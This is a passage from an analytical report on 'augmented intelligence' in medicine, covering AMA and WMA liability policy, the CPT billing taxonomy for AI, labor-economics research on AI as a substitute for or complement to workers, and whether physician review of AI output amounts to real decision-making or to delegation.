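Most of the AMA's positions on liability date from 2019. They are what the AMA lobbies for, and courts are not bound by them. The general principle is that liability should encourage whoever best knows a system's risks, and can best prevent harm, to do so. The policy then adds specific clauses:

- If a mandate to use an AI system prevents the mitigation of risk and harm, whoever issued the mandate must bear all applicable liability.
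- Developers of autonomous systems for screening, diagnosis or treatment must accept the liability that arises directly from system failure or misdiagnosis. They should do so through measures such as medical liability insurance and in their agreements with users.
- If a contract forbids people to disclose flaws, malfunctions or harm to patients, whoever initiates or enforces that gag clause assumes liability for any harm, and insurers should not pay for the system.
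- Physicians should not be liable for a technology's performance when they neither know nor have reason to know of concerns about its quality and safety.

The delegates added the last clause to the policy after the 2024 debate. The clause on developers had industry support. In 2018, the developer of IDx-DR, a practicing physician, told the Federal Trade Commission that companies with autonomous clinical systems must assume medical liability.

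No clause requires the developer of an assistive system to do the same. The trustees had gone further in the discussion that preceded their 2019 recommendations, which became policy. They wrote that where use of a system is mandatory, its developer, the body that mandates it, or both should bear liability, "whether fully autonomous or assistive".

In the earlier example, a patient's allergy appears only in a referral letter that the antibiotic program does not read. If the program counts as assistive, the clause on developers does not apply to the vendor. If the hospital requires doctors to use the program but lets them reject its proposals, it can argue that its mandate did not prevent anyone from mitigating the harm, because the doctor could have rejected the proposal. The power to override, which makes the program look like augmentation, then also protects the hospital. The clause does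 not settle whether a doctor with two minutes for each patient had a real chance to use that power.

The protection for physicians who had no reason to know of a problem may not help her either. The AMA also wants developers to disclose the limitations of their products. If the vendor has told a doctor that the program ignores letters, she arguably has reason to know of the problem, so a disclosure meant to help her could remove her protection. She would have to rely on the general principle, under which the vendor might still be responsible for its choice of inputs, or the hospital for how it set up the program.

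The AMA does not want doctors to bear all the liability, and its then president, Jesse Ehrenfeld, told TechNation that placing it all on the end user "seems misguided". But under these clauses doctors are most exposed to liability when a system is called assistive, which would give developers a reason to choose that label.

### The World Medical Association changes its text

The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national medical associations, adopted the term in 2019. WMA (2019) justified it much as the AMA had, on the grounds that such systems are intended to coexist with human decision-making. It went further than the AMA on liability, stating that developers of health care AI and those who mandate its use "must be accountable and liable" for harm from malfunctions or inaccurate output. A footnote defined "health care AI" as systems that augment rather than replace clinicians'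 work, so the statement covered the assistive products that the AMA's clause on developers leaves out.

The WMA replaced that statement in October 2025. The new statement calls augmented intelligence a "framing" that "enables more effective advocacy", especially with policymakers and regulators who default to the broader term (WMA, 2025). In it, the WMA also asks for a "physician in the loop", meaning that a licensed physician, "rather than any user", must review AI outputs and keep final authority over them before they affect care. It holds that final responsibility and accountability for diagnosis and therapy "must always lie with the physician". On liability, however, it asks for accountability that is "shared and proportional" to each party's role in design, deployment and use, and that does not default to one party alone.

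These demands fit together if final responsibility means a professional duty to decide and to answer to the patient, and liability means an obligation to pay compensation. A surgeon can owe a patient an explanation for a failed hip implant while the manufacturer pays the compensation. In the antibiotic case, the doctor would explain what happened, and the doctor, the hospital and the vendor would each pay according to their contribution to the harm.

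This reading is hard to defend because the WMA uses "accountability" in both passages. The passages conflict most clearly when the physician contributed almost nothing. The WMA concedes that AI may perform some well-defined tasks independently, under human accountability. If a program misreads a retinal image that no doctor reviews, the physician who ordered the test has a small share of the accountability under the proportional rule, but final accountability for the diagnosis under the other. The WMA does not say which rule takes precedence, so a vendor's lawyer could cite the passage on final accountability and the doctor's lawyer the one on proportional accountability.

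In 2019 the WMA said that developers and bodies that mandate AI use must be liable. Its 2025 list of liable parties includes physicians. The WMA therefore accepted more responsibility for doctors in the same document that claimed the final decision for them. Critics who make the second claim, that the framing shifts blame to users, usually attribute the shift to vendors or managers, but here the users' own organization shifted some of the blame in return for authority.

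### The billing taxonomy

The AMA also maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes American doctors use to bill insurers. Appendix S of CPT sorts AI services into three categories, from assistive through augmentative to autonomous. Software that the AMA's policies call augmented intelligence may therefore be classed as assistive or autonomous for billing.

*Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* (AMA, 2025) classified a service largely by the work the machine did on behalf of the physician. In May 2026 the panel that edits the CPT codes revised the taxonomy. The new *CPT Appendix S* bases the category on the software's output and the role of that output in care. The table applies both versions to prescribing. The examples in the last column are illustrations, not the AMA's own.

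| Category | Older text: the machine's work | May 2026 text: the software's output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Detects relevant data without analysis or conclusions | Relevant data, with no derived score or classification and no conclusion | Highlights the patient's abnormal test results |
| Augmentative | Analyzes or quantifies data to yield a clinically meaningful output | A new score, index or classification, with no independent conclusion | Shows a risk score for resistance to each drug |
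| Autonomous, Level I | Draws conclusions and offers options that a physician must act on | A specific recommendation that a physician implements or rejects | Names one drug beside an "accept" button |
| Autonomous, Level II | Initiates options, with an alert or a chance to override | A recommendation that takes effect unless someone negates it in time | Sends the order after ten minutes unless the doctor objects |
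| Autonomous, Level III | Initiates treatment, which a physician must take the initiative to contest | Treatment that starts automatically and continues unless a physician intervenes | Starts the drug and adjusts the dose |

The antibiotic program fits Level I in both versions. But under the new version, autonomous software should also report the parameters behind its recommendation, so a program that shows only a drug's name would not meet the standard. The Dutch bar-chart tool, which recommends no single drug, looks augmentative.

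The AMA's documents therefore classify the same program in two ways. In 2019 the trustees gave clinical decision support as their example of assistive software, which includes a program that proposes an antibiotic. Appendix S classifies that program as autonomous. If the liability clause used the billing definition, the vendor would have to accept liability when the program fails, but the AMA has not linked the two. Under the billing definitions, the delegates' June 2026 principle would even rule out the accept button. The delegates probably meant, more loosely, that a physician should make the final decision, which Level I preserves.

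In *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, the AMA explained that applicants had struggled with the boundary between assistive and augmentative, and that physicians wanted to know when they had to interpret a result themselves. The AMA described the taxonomy as "output-based since its establishment", but this is hard to reconcile with the older wording, which classified software by the part of the physician's work it had taken over. That criterion is close to asking what the physician had delegated. A reviewer can apply the output test more easily because a vendor's documents show what the software produces. Neither version measures what doctors do with the output.

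The revision also changes how the codes describe physicians' work. The older text required a physician or another qualified professional to interpret and report the results of both assistive and augmentative software. The new text keeps that requirement for assistive software but no longer states it explicitly for augmentative software, where it notes that existing codes typically capture the related physician work.

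### Protecting patients or protecting territory

Medical associations might favor the language of augmentation to protect patients from unchecked machines, or to protect doctors' authority and income from competitors. Much of what they have done fits both explanations.

Several of the AMA's demands mean extra work for doctors. Its policy asks for documentation in the medical record when AI directly affects care, and for disclosure when AI influences a decision at the point of care. The refusal to pay for systems covered by gag clauses protects patients regardless of who treats them. The AMA has also recognized when a review exists only on paper. Its 2024 principles cited ProPublica's reporting that the insurer Cigna had denied 300,000 claims in two months, with an average review of 1.2 seconds per claim, or about 100 hours in total. The AMA has not tried to keep autonomous software out of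 medicine altogether. Its 2019 policy supports payment for AI systems that improve care, and the billing codes include one for retinal imaging that needs no physician's interpretation. The number of CPT codes with an AI classification has grown from one in 2021 to 43.

Some evidence also suggests that the profession was defending its position. The 2018 report described the lack of an AI policy as a "strategic disadvantage" for the AMA in public debate, and the AMA's announcement of its first policy referred to the "irreplaceable human clinician". The AMA opposes any requirement by insurers, hospitals or governments that doctors use AI as a condition of licensure or payment. When federal regulators required physicians to make reasonable efforts to prevent discrimination by clinical algorithms, the AMA supported the ban on discrimination but strongly opposed the new liability.

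The definition of a "qualified human" is harder to explain by patient safety alone. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026) reproduces the AMA's current policy, which requires this person to be a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. Such a physician is more likely to notice an error, but the definition excludes a hospital pharmacist who specializes in antibiotics and may catch a bad proposal sooner than a junior doctor would. It also fits poorly with the intended use of IDx-DR, a program for primary care providers who may have no expertise in diabetic eye disease and could not do the program's job unaided. Their patients may gain the most from it. The policy does allow "few exceptions" to the rule that a qualified human should be in the loop.

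The two explanations imply different positions when software does better without a physician's review, or when another professional can review it equally well. An association concerned only with patients would stop insisting on physician review in those cases. The AMA requires clinical validation before insurers pay for AI, but its June 2026 principle does not depend on evidence that physician oversight improves results. Tyroch, a physician, proposed going further, with model legislation against AI as a "prescriptive or care management substitute for a physician" and no exception for a system that outperforms physicians.

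The associations defend the term "augmented intelligence" mainly by pointing to the physician's role as final decision-maker and as an advocate before regulators. Patients' protection comes from the accompanying rules on validation, disclosure, gag clauses and audits. A hospital could apply all of those rules to its antibiotic program and still call the program artificial intelligence.

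## Substitutes and complements in labor economics

In 2018 an AMA council listed the uncertain employment outlook of health care professionals among the challenges of AI. The name "augmented intelligence" doesn't resolve this concern, because a program can leave a doctor in charge of every prescription and still reduce the number of doctors a hospital needs. Labor economists call a technology a substitute for a kind of labor if it lowers demand for that labor, and a complement if it raises demand. The classification depends on how many doctors hospitals want to hire after adopting the program, and at what pay, much more than on whether doctors weigh each proposal or accept it unread.

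### A job as a set of tasks

Much of this research uses the task model, which Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) set out in *Automation and New Tasks*. To produce anything, a firm must get a series of tasks done, and it gives each one to people or to machines, depending on what machines can do and which costs less. Treating an infection, for example, takes an examination, laboratory tests, the choice of a drug, an order to the pharmacy and a conversation with the patient. The firm's payroll then depends on two numbers:

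total wages = value added × labor's share

Value added is what the firm earns after paying for its supplies, and labor's share is the part that goes to workers. In the simplest version of the model, spending is split equally across tasks, so labor's share is the fraction of tasks that people do. Suppose the tasks run from N − 1 to N, in increasing order of people's advantage over machines, and machines do every task up to I. Labor's share is then N − I.

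Suppose a clinic has value added of $10 million a year, and its staff do 60% of the tasks and earn $6 million. It buys software that takes over a sixth of the staff's tasks. Labor's share falls to 50%, and this displacement effect would cut total wages to $5 million if nothing else changed. But the software costs less than the people did, so the clinic can lower its prices and treat more patients, which creates more work on the tasks that people still do. If this productivity effect raises value added to $11 million, total wages recover to $5.5 million. They would return to $6 million only if value added reached $12 million.

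Wages can also recover through the reinstatement effect, in which new tasks arise that people do better than machines, such as tracing resistant bacteria through the clinic's records or auditing the software. N rises, and if labor's share returns to 56%, wages reach $6.16 million.

Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation a "so-so technology" when it is just good enough to replace workers but adds little productivity, so that almost nothing offsets the displacement. Applying the model to American industries, they attributed slower employment growth over three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

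### Where augmentation enters

In the theory of economic growth, a labor-augmenting technology multiplies what workers produce in the tasks they already do, as if there were more of them. It changes neither I nor N, so in the simplest version of the model it leaves labor's share alone. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, an essay for the Brookings Institution's Hamilton Project, place it among five types of technology:

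| Type | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labor's share | Good for workers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | May rise or fall | About the same | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | May rise or fall | About the same | Ambiguous |
| Automating | Robot that installs cable | Falls | Falls | No |
| Expertise-leveling | Blood oximeter that lets a technician do what took a laboratory | Rises for newcomers, may fall for incumbents | May rise or fall | Ambiguous |
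| Task-creating | Ethernet and fiber optics, which need new skills to install | Rises | Rises | Yes |

The antibiotic program could belong in several rows. It automates the choice of a drug, it makes the doctor faster at the rest of the consultation, and it might let a nurse practitioner treat infections that used to need a doctor. Output per doctor is easy for a hospital to measure, but it rises even if she accepts every proposal unread, so the hospital can't tell from it whether she still makes the decisions.

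David Autor, a co-author of that essay, has also measured augmentation in another sense. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) collected eight decades of new job titles, such as wind turbine technician and sommelier, and linked them to US census records and patents. They counted a patent as augmenting an occupation if it complemented the occupation's output, and as automating it if it substituted for the occupation's labor inputs. Luohan Academy's summary of a talk by Autor, also titled *New Frontiers*, reports that about 63.5% of employment in 2018 was in work that did not exist in 1940.

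New work appeared faster where augmenting inventions were common. Those inventions raised demand for the occupation, while automating ones lowered it. This correlation might only mean that inventors follow growing occupations, so Autor, Chin and colleagues (2022), in the working-paper version, used changes in the flow of patents that stemmed from breakthroughs two decades earlier, and concluded that the effects were causal. However, the same occupations tended to receive both kinds of invention. Over the last four decades, the job-reducing effect of automation has grown stronger, while the job-creating effect of augmentation has not. The new work also did not always go to the people who had lost the old work. Acemoglu and colleagues note that after 1980 automation mostly removed factory and clerical jobs, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial.

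Autor has co-written one paper in which augmentation raises the demand for labor and another in which labor-augmenting technology has an ambiguous effect on it. The two papers are compatible because they define augmentation differently. A faster cable stripper is labor-augmenting in the growth theorist's sense, but not in the other sense, because it gives electricians nothing new to install.

### How a better tool can cut jobs

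Labor-augmenting technology can raise or lower employment, depending on how buyers respond to lower prices. Suppose a tool doubles what each worker produces, and competition then halves the price. The price elasticity of demand, e, measures how strongly buyers respond. If e is constant, halving the price multiplies the quantity they buy by 2^e. Since each worker produces twice as much, the number of workers needed changes by a factor of 2^e/2.

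| Elasticity e | Quantity sold | Workers needed | Jobs left of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 | 71 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 1 | 100 |
| 2 | × 4 | × 2 | 200 |

At a demand elasticity of 0.5, the tool augments all 71 remaining workers, who may well like it, but 29 others have lost their jobs. This can happen even if the tool takes over no decisions. The loss can also come as lower pay. Revenue changes by the same factor as employment, so an employer who kept all 100 workers would take in 29% less per worker. If an employer without competitors keeps its price the same, buyers want no more than before, and employment halves at any elasticity.

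Most tools speed up only part of a job. If doctors spend a tenth of their time prescribing and the antibiotic program halves that time, output per doctor rises by about 5%. If the elasticity of demand is 0.5, the hospital then needs 97 or 98 doctors for every 100 it needed before. The elasticity for treating infections may be lower, since cheaper treatment doesn't cause more infections, although it would bring in some people who now go untreated.

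### The Turing Trap and a reply

Erik Brynjolfsson set out his warning about workers' bargaining power in *The Turing Trap* (2022). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to test machines by whether they could pass for people, and researchers have since pursued machines that match human abilities.
2. The better a machine imitates a worker, the more easily an employer can use it in the worker's place.
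3. Workers whom employers can easily replace lose bargaining power over pay, and political influence along with it.
4. People without economic or political power cannot make those who control the technology share its gains, so they have no way out. This is what makes it a trap.
5. Machines that do what people cannot do keep people necessary, and they create more value than imitations.
6. Technologists, managers and policymakers have excessive incentives to automate, partly because taxes favor capital over labor.

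Society should therefore shift the incentives toward augmentation. Brynjolfsson supported the fifth premise with a thought experiment about Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek myth. If Daedalus had automated all the work of ancient Greece, nobody would have had to labor, but everyone would still have lived with ancient Greek goods and medicine.

In *Do We Want Less Automation?* and *The Turing Transformation*, both from 2023, Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb accept that machines replace people in tasks, but point out that a job contains many tasks. If one scarce skill has kept most people from doing a job, automating that skill lets many more people do the job and raises the value of the other skills they bring. In their view, inequality depends more on whose tasks machines take over than on whether machines take over any.

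Suppose the antibiotic program becomes reliable enough for a nurse practitioner to treat a urinary infection without a doctor. The program has automated a doctor's task and augmented the nurse, who might be better than the doctor at persuading patients to finish the course.

Ride-hailing apps removed drivers' need to know a city's streets. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that American taxi drivers and chauffeurs earned 67% of the economy-wide average in 2000 and 55% in 2018. They also report that the number of drivers rose about 60%, but the counts in their notes, 288,971 and 780,371, give a rise of 170%. Either way, drivers who had learned the streets lost their advantage, and many other people got work they preferred to their alternatives.

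The benefit may also be temporary. During the Industrial Revolution, machines that spun yarn cheaply increased the number of weavers needed. Factories then took over weaving, and weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early decades of the nineteenth century. The argument of Brynjolfsson's opponents holds only if people keep some part of the job, which can then become more valuable. His fourth premise is most plausible if machines learn to do nearly every part. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much work will be left for people, and no one can determine that from the design of a single tool.

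### Young workers in exposed occupations

If AI is replacing workers, payroll records should show it. In the latest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used monthly records from the payroll company ADP for firms they could follow from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms employed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. The researchers divided occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how susceptible their tasks are to language models, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

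By June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Firms had hired fewer young people into exposed occupations but had not lost more of those they already employed.

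The 19% headline figure comes from a simpler comparison than the 16% relative decline that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported after adjusting for shocks to particular firms. The simpler comparison gave 15% for July 2025, so the gap has widened by about four points since then.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated substitutes from complements by averaging, for each occupation, Anthropic's classification of Claude conversations as automating or augmenting. Among the youngest workers, each additional standard deviation of automating use was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower. Complementary use was associated with small gains for workers over 40, but its pattern across occupations was mixed. Earlier versions of the paper called complementary use "augmentation", but the paper has since dropped the term because it has a different meaning in growth theory.

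One theory is that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, and complements the tacit knowledge that comes with practice. If this holds in hospitals, a program that prescribes from a guideline would help senior doctors and compete with junior ones. A hospital could then hire fewer beginners and still truthfully tell its staff that AI was augmenting them.

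The study's main weaknesses concern what else might explain the gap:

- **Earlier trends.** Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic. The researchers answer that the relative position of exposed occupations had returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level by November 2022 and has since fallen below it.
- **Interest rates.** Higher rates might have hurt the same occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that rates are a poor explanation for the fall in entry-level hiring. In the latest data, adjusting for exposure to rates barely changes the estimate.
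- **Education.** Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves this to about 9 points. Adjusting also for interest rates and remote work leaves 8, a difference that could be due to chance. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be replacing what colleges teach.
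- **The sample.** The divergence is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

The main results on automating use classify occupations by conversations released in March 2025, more than two years after the study period begins, so the way people used Claude may partly reflect changes that firms had already made. The conversations also come from one AI company and don't show what people do outside them.

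Other data suggest smaller effects. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect on earnings or hours among Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their own results early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused. The payroll data are good evidence that fewer young people are getting into exposed jobs, but weaker evidence that the difference between automating and complementary AI explains the decline.

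### Patents and countries

Patents offer earlier evidence of where the technology is going. In *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap*, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) draw on an analysis of 24,758 AI-related patents from about a decade and conclude that automation dominates. Most of the patents concern predictable tasks that people do alone, and few concern collaboration. In health care, patents for reading scans outnumber those for tools such as patient-specific therapy planning. Constantinides and Quercia blame incentives to cut costs and the weak influence of human-computer interaction research. Only 13.4% of papers from that field's main conferences have been cited in patents, compared with 25% from fields such as computer vision. The separation between human-computer interaction and AI research in the 1990s may still affect what companies build.

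The patents show what inventors thought worth protecting, not what employers bought or what happened to staff. A predictable task that one person does alone may be easy to automate, but that person may still keep their job. *New Frontiers* is stronger evidence about jobs because it linked its patents to later employment.

The same task can also be open to automation in one country and not in another. For *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) had a language model classify 18,797 tasks in each of 124 economies. A task counted as exposed if available technology could feasibly take over a meaningful part of the labor, and the model also classified whether that would replace workers, augment them, or do either. The share of exposed tasks ranged from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. In low-income countries, 43.2% of task classifications were exposed under American conditions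 but not local ones, often because firms lacked machinery, digital records or connected systems.

In every country, more tasks were suited only to replacing workers than only to augmenting them. But in roughly 45% to 55% of exposed tasks, the technology could do either, with neither clearly more typical. In these cases, knowing the task and the country was not enough to tell whether the technology would substitute for workers or complement them. The classifications helped predict which firms use advanced technology and how much people use AI at work. Those checks do not show whether workers kept their tasks, so the split between replacing and augmenting still rests on the model's classifications.

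### Policies that favor complements

In July 2025 the Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* promised that AI would complement Americans' work, not replace it. Its measures for workers were mainly training in AI skills, retraining for those who lose their jobs, and government research on AI's effects on employment. These measures would be useful if AI did replace workers, but they do not require companies that build or buy AI to avoid replacing them.

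Acemoglu and colleagues want governments to influence which technologies companies build. They define pro-worker technology as technology that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They illustrate the idea with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. The first guides "any kid with a screwdriver" through a repair, and would lower mechanics' pay even if airlines hired more of them. The second suggests tests and helps mechanics diagnose rarer faults, though it also helps novices compete with veterans. The third trains mechanics to service spacecraft, a job so few people have yet that almost no one would be hurt by the new competition.

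They argue that the market produces too few tools of the last kind. Managers may automate to weaken workers' bargaining power even when this lowers productivity, AI companies already know how to sell automation, and many researchers want to build machines that exceed all human abilities. Their nine proposals include using public spending on health care and education to favor such tools, taxing labor and equipment more equally, strengthening competition among AI companies, giving workers a voice in how employers deploy AI, and protecting people whose work companies use to train AI.

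They also propose loosening occupational licenses so that nurse practitioners with better tools can do some of what doctors do. This proposal conflicts with the AMA's policy that a licensed physician should oversee AI. They note that the AMA has resisted wider roles for nurse practitioners for decades. A rule that requires doctors can protect their jobs and prevent AI from augmenting nurses.

In *wtf is pro worker ai*, Gans found the definition paradoxical. Expertise is expensive partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people a capability tends to lower its price. He pointed out that schools do the same, and nobody opposes teaching everyone to read because it reduced the pay of the few who already could. He thought economists should first identify what the market fails to price, as they did with pollution, and he saw no clear link between such a failure and most of the nine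 proposals.

Gans's point about literacy is a good objection to treating every loss to incumbents as a harm to workers, but Acemoglu and colleagues do not quite do that. They call expertise-leveling tools ambiguous and recognize their benefits. They also claim that managers automate to reduce workers' bargaining power, which is the kind of market failure Gans asks for, and their tax proposal addresses a distortion directly. But several of their other proposals, such as more AI expertise in government, would make sense whether or not the market favored automation.

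Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts policies by purpose instead of relying on one definition. Brakes slow automation, steers influence employers' and workers' choices, buffers soften losses, and shifts change the role of paid work, for example through a shorter working week or public ownership of AI wealth. It acknowledges that there is no consensus on AI's effects on jobs so far.

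Some of its examples of brakes are already law, while others, such as requirements that employers assess the effects of automation before they introduce it, are still bills. In 2025 Illinois prohibited using AI in place of community college faculty and mental health professionals. California's 2024 law requires human judgment when algorithms shape sensitive decisions such as health insurance benefits, and a politically varied group of states has followed with similar rules. These laws partly aim to protect consumers, and they may do little to protect jobs, because requiring a human to review each decision does not by itself require many humans. The 100 hours of claim reviews reported at the insurer Cigna, for example, amount to two and a half weeks' work for one person.

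### Can regulators tell the two apart in advance?

A regulator deciding whether the antibiotic program will complement or replace doctors would need to know how much of their time it saves, whether cheaper treatment brings in more patients, whether nurses may use it, and what the hospital will do with the savings. The vendor cannot know most of this before the sale, and some of it depends on decisions the hospital has not yet made.

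Acemoglu and colleagues give an example that is awkward for their own proposal. Empowerment Companion is an assistant for low-paid workers, first used by cleaners, that prompts them through each job, answers questions and checks the results by camera. Amazon's Flex app hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues call the first potentially pro-worker and the second not, yet guess that the technology differs little. They think the difference is intention, and they cannot say whether employers will end up using Empowerment Companion the way Amazon uses Flex.

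*New Frontiers* provides the best evidence that advance classification can work. It classified inventions using patent text written before much of the change in employment, and the categories were associated with different employment outcomes on average. A government research agency that funds hundreds of projects could use such a method to shift spending toward complements and tolerate many mistakes. A regulator ruling on a single product has less room for error. Companies would also learn to describe their products in whatever terms got them better treatment, as the AMA's liability clauses might already encourage developers to call a system assistive.

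Some policies don't require officials to classify a technology as a substitute or a complement. Equal taxes on labor and software apply whatever the software does. Worker bargaining leaves the judgment to people who know how a workplace uses a tool, although only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to unions. Illinois's ban depends on who does a job, which an inspector can check, but it doesn't regulate how many people do it or what they earn.

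A public hospital buying the antibiotic program could go further by publishing staffing, pay and the hiring of junior doctors before the purchase and each year afterwards, and by making renewal of the contract depend on these figures. The figures would not prove that the program caused a change, since budgets and patient numbers vary too, but doctors could use them to hold the hospital to its claim that AI will augment them.

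## When approving a machine's output amounts to delegation

A hospital can keep its doctors even if they no longer choose the drugs, so its staffing figures can't be used to tell who does. The claim that the augmentation framing hides delegation depends on doctors accepting whatever the program proposes. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that they do, because a doctor who accepts 98 of 100 proposals may have checked them all and found 98 good ones.

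A good test of whether a reviewer has delegated a choice to a machine is whether she would refuse a bad proposal. If she probably would, her approval is her own decision, even in a month when no bad proposal turns up. If not, she has delegated the choice.

### Five conditions for a real decision

Nobody can observe whether a doctor would have refused a bad proposal, but four conditions make it likely that she would, and a fifth is evidence that the other four hold.

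A clinician approving a machine's output needs time to read everything relevant to the decision. If the notes and the referral letter take five minutes to read and the ward allows two, she will often miss a patient's allergy, however careful she is.

She also needs information from outside the program. Without the letter she can't notice the allergy, and an explanation of the program's reasoning would not mention the allergy.

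Competence means that the doctor could choose an antibiotic herself. An infectious disease specialist may see at once that a proposal is odd for the patient, while a doctor in her first month may recognize only that the drug is an antibiotic.

A doctor's authority to refuse the machine's recommendation has to exist in practice as well as in the hospital's policy. If accepting takes one click but refusing takes a written justification and a call to the pharmacy, and managers rank doctors by how often they accept, few doctors will refuse.

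Finally, the doctor has to refuse some proposals. Suppose the program is wrong in 5% of cases and she would catch half of the mistakes. She would then refuse at least one proposal in 40, on average. Her chance of accepting 100 in a row would be about 8%, and of accepting 300 in a row about one in 2,000. After 300 straight acceptances, either the program is probably much better than the hospital thinks or she isn't reviewing its proposals. The hospital could find out which by planting bad proposals in a training exercise, much as airports insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images that screeners watch.

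Green found three recurring elements in the policies that require "meaningful" human input: the reviewer has the competence and authority to disagree, understands how the algorithm works, and independently considers all the relevant information. The list does not include refusals to approve the algorithm's output, which an auditor could count.

Green doubts that such requirements improve decisions. Many American courts use risk scores when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, and judges are free to reject them. They often do, usually to detain people the algorithm would release, and are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. These judges have not delegated their decisions, so the claim about hidden delegation is wrong about them. But their review doesn't protect defendants either. The five conditions can show whose decision it was,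 but they can't guarantee that it was good.

### Levels of automation and Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers usually classify such arrangements by how they are designed. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles at MIT, described ten levels of automation. In the version engineers usually quote, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a set of options at level 2 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it in time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

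The accept button puts the antibiotic program at level 5. A version that sends the order after ten minutes unless the doctor objects would be at level 6, and the Dutch bar chart is at level 2. The scale describes what a design permits, so the program stays at level 5 even if a doctor clicks "accept" without reading, although the patient then gets the same drug as at level 7.

Loi and Spielkamp doubt that "fully automated" is a clear category, because someone always controls the automation. They add that the degree of automation is a poor guide to what deserves attention. Software that calculates risk scores for a criminal court automates only part of a decision, but it may matter more than software that translates company news with no human help.

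The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why an operator's role tends to become empty. Designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, but they leave her to do whatever they could not automate and to monitor a system they installed because it performs better than she does. People are bad at watching for rare faults over long periods. If the computer uses more data than the operator can follow, she can't check its reasoning, only whether the result looks acceptable. Her skills also fade without practice, although the cases that still need her are the hard ones. Bainbridge concluded that a system that rarely needs human help may need the most investment in operator training.

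Her argument implies that a better antibiotic program could make a doctor's review worse, because the doctor would see fewer mistakes, have less reason to look for them, and get less practice in choosing drugs.

### What review does to the error rate

Even a reviewer who pays attention can make little difference to the error rate. Suppose a program is wrong in 5% of cases, and the doctor reviewing its proposals catches a fifth of the errors but wrongly overrides 1% of the correct proposals. In 10,000 cases, the program makes 500 errors. The doctor fixes 100 of them but overrides 95 of the 9,500 correct proposals, which leaves 495 errors, a rate of 4.95%.

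In general, if e is the machine's error rate, c the share of errors the reviewer catches, and w the share of correct outputs she wrongly overrides, then

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Review reduces errors only if ec is greater than (1 − e)w.

| Machine's error rate | Errors caught | Correct outputs wrongly overridden | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 1% | 4.95% |
| 5% | 20% | 3% | 6.85% |
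| 5% | 60% | 1% | 2.95% |
| 20% | 20% | 1% | 16.8% |
| 1% | 20% | 1% | 1.79% |
| 1% | 60% | 1% | 1.39% |

If the program errs in 5% of cases, the doctor's review reduces total errors only if her catch rate is more than 19 times her rate of wrong overrides. If it errs in 1% of cases, the ratio has to exceed 99. A doctor who catches 60% of errors can therefore improve the results of a mediocre program and, with the same skill, worsen those of a very good one.

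The hospital couldn't learn much from the override rate alone. In the first row she overrides just under 2% of proposals (195 in 10,000), and almost half of those overrides are mistakes.

The formula counts all errors equally. A doctor who often misses it when the machine proposes a second-best drug, but catches every dangerous allergy, is useful even if the total number of errors barely changes. The formula also assumes that overriding a correct proposal always produces a wrong treatment, but two antibiotics are often equally good. Both points favor review, so a hospital should measure harm to patients before concluding that review is useless.

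In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology with CORA, a system that searches medical documents and answers with citations. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources and could change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

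The paper's counts also imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians reviewing its answers corrected 31 of the 92 wrong ones, about a third, but finished with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases in which CORA was right, about a tenth. Although CORA made these physicians much more accurate, their review raised the error rate from 12.5% for CORA alone to 17.4% for CORA and the physicians together.

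### Teams of people and AI

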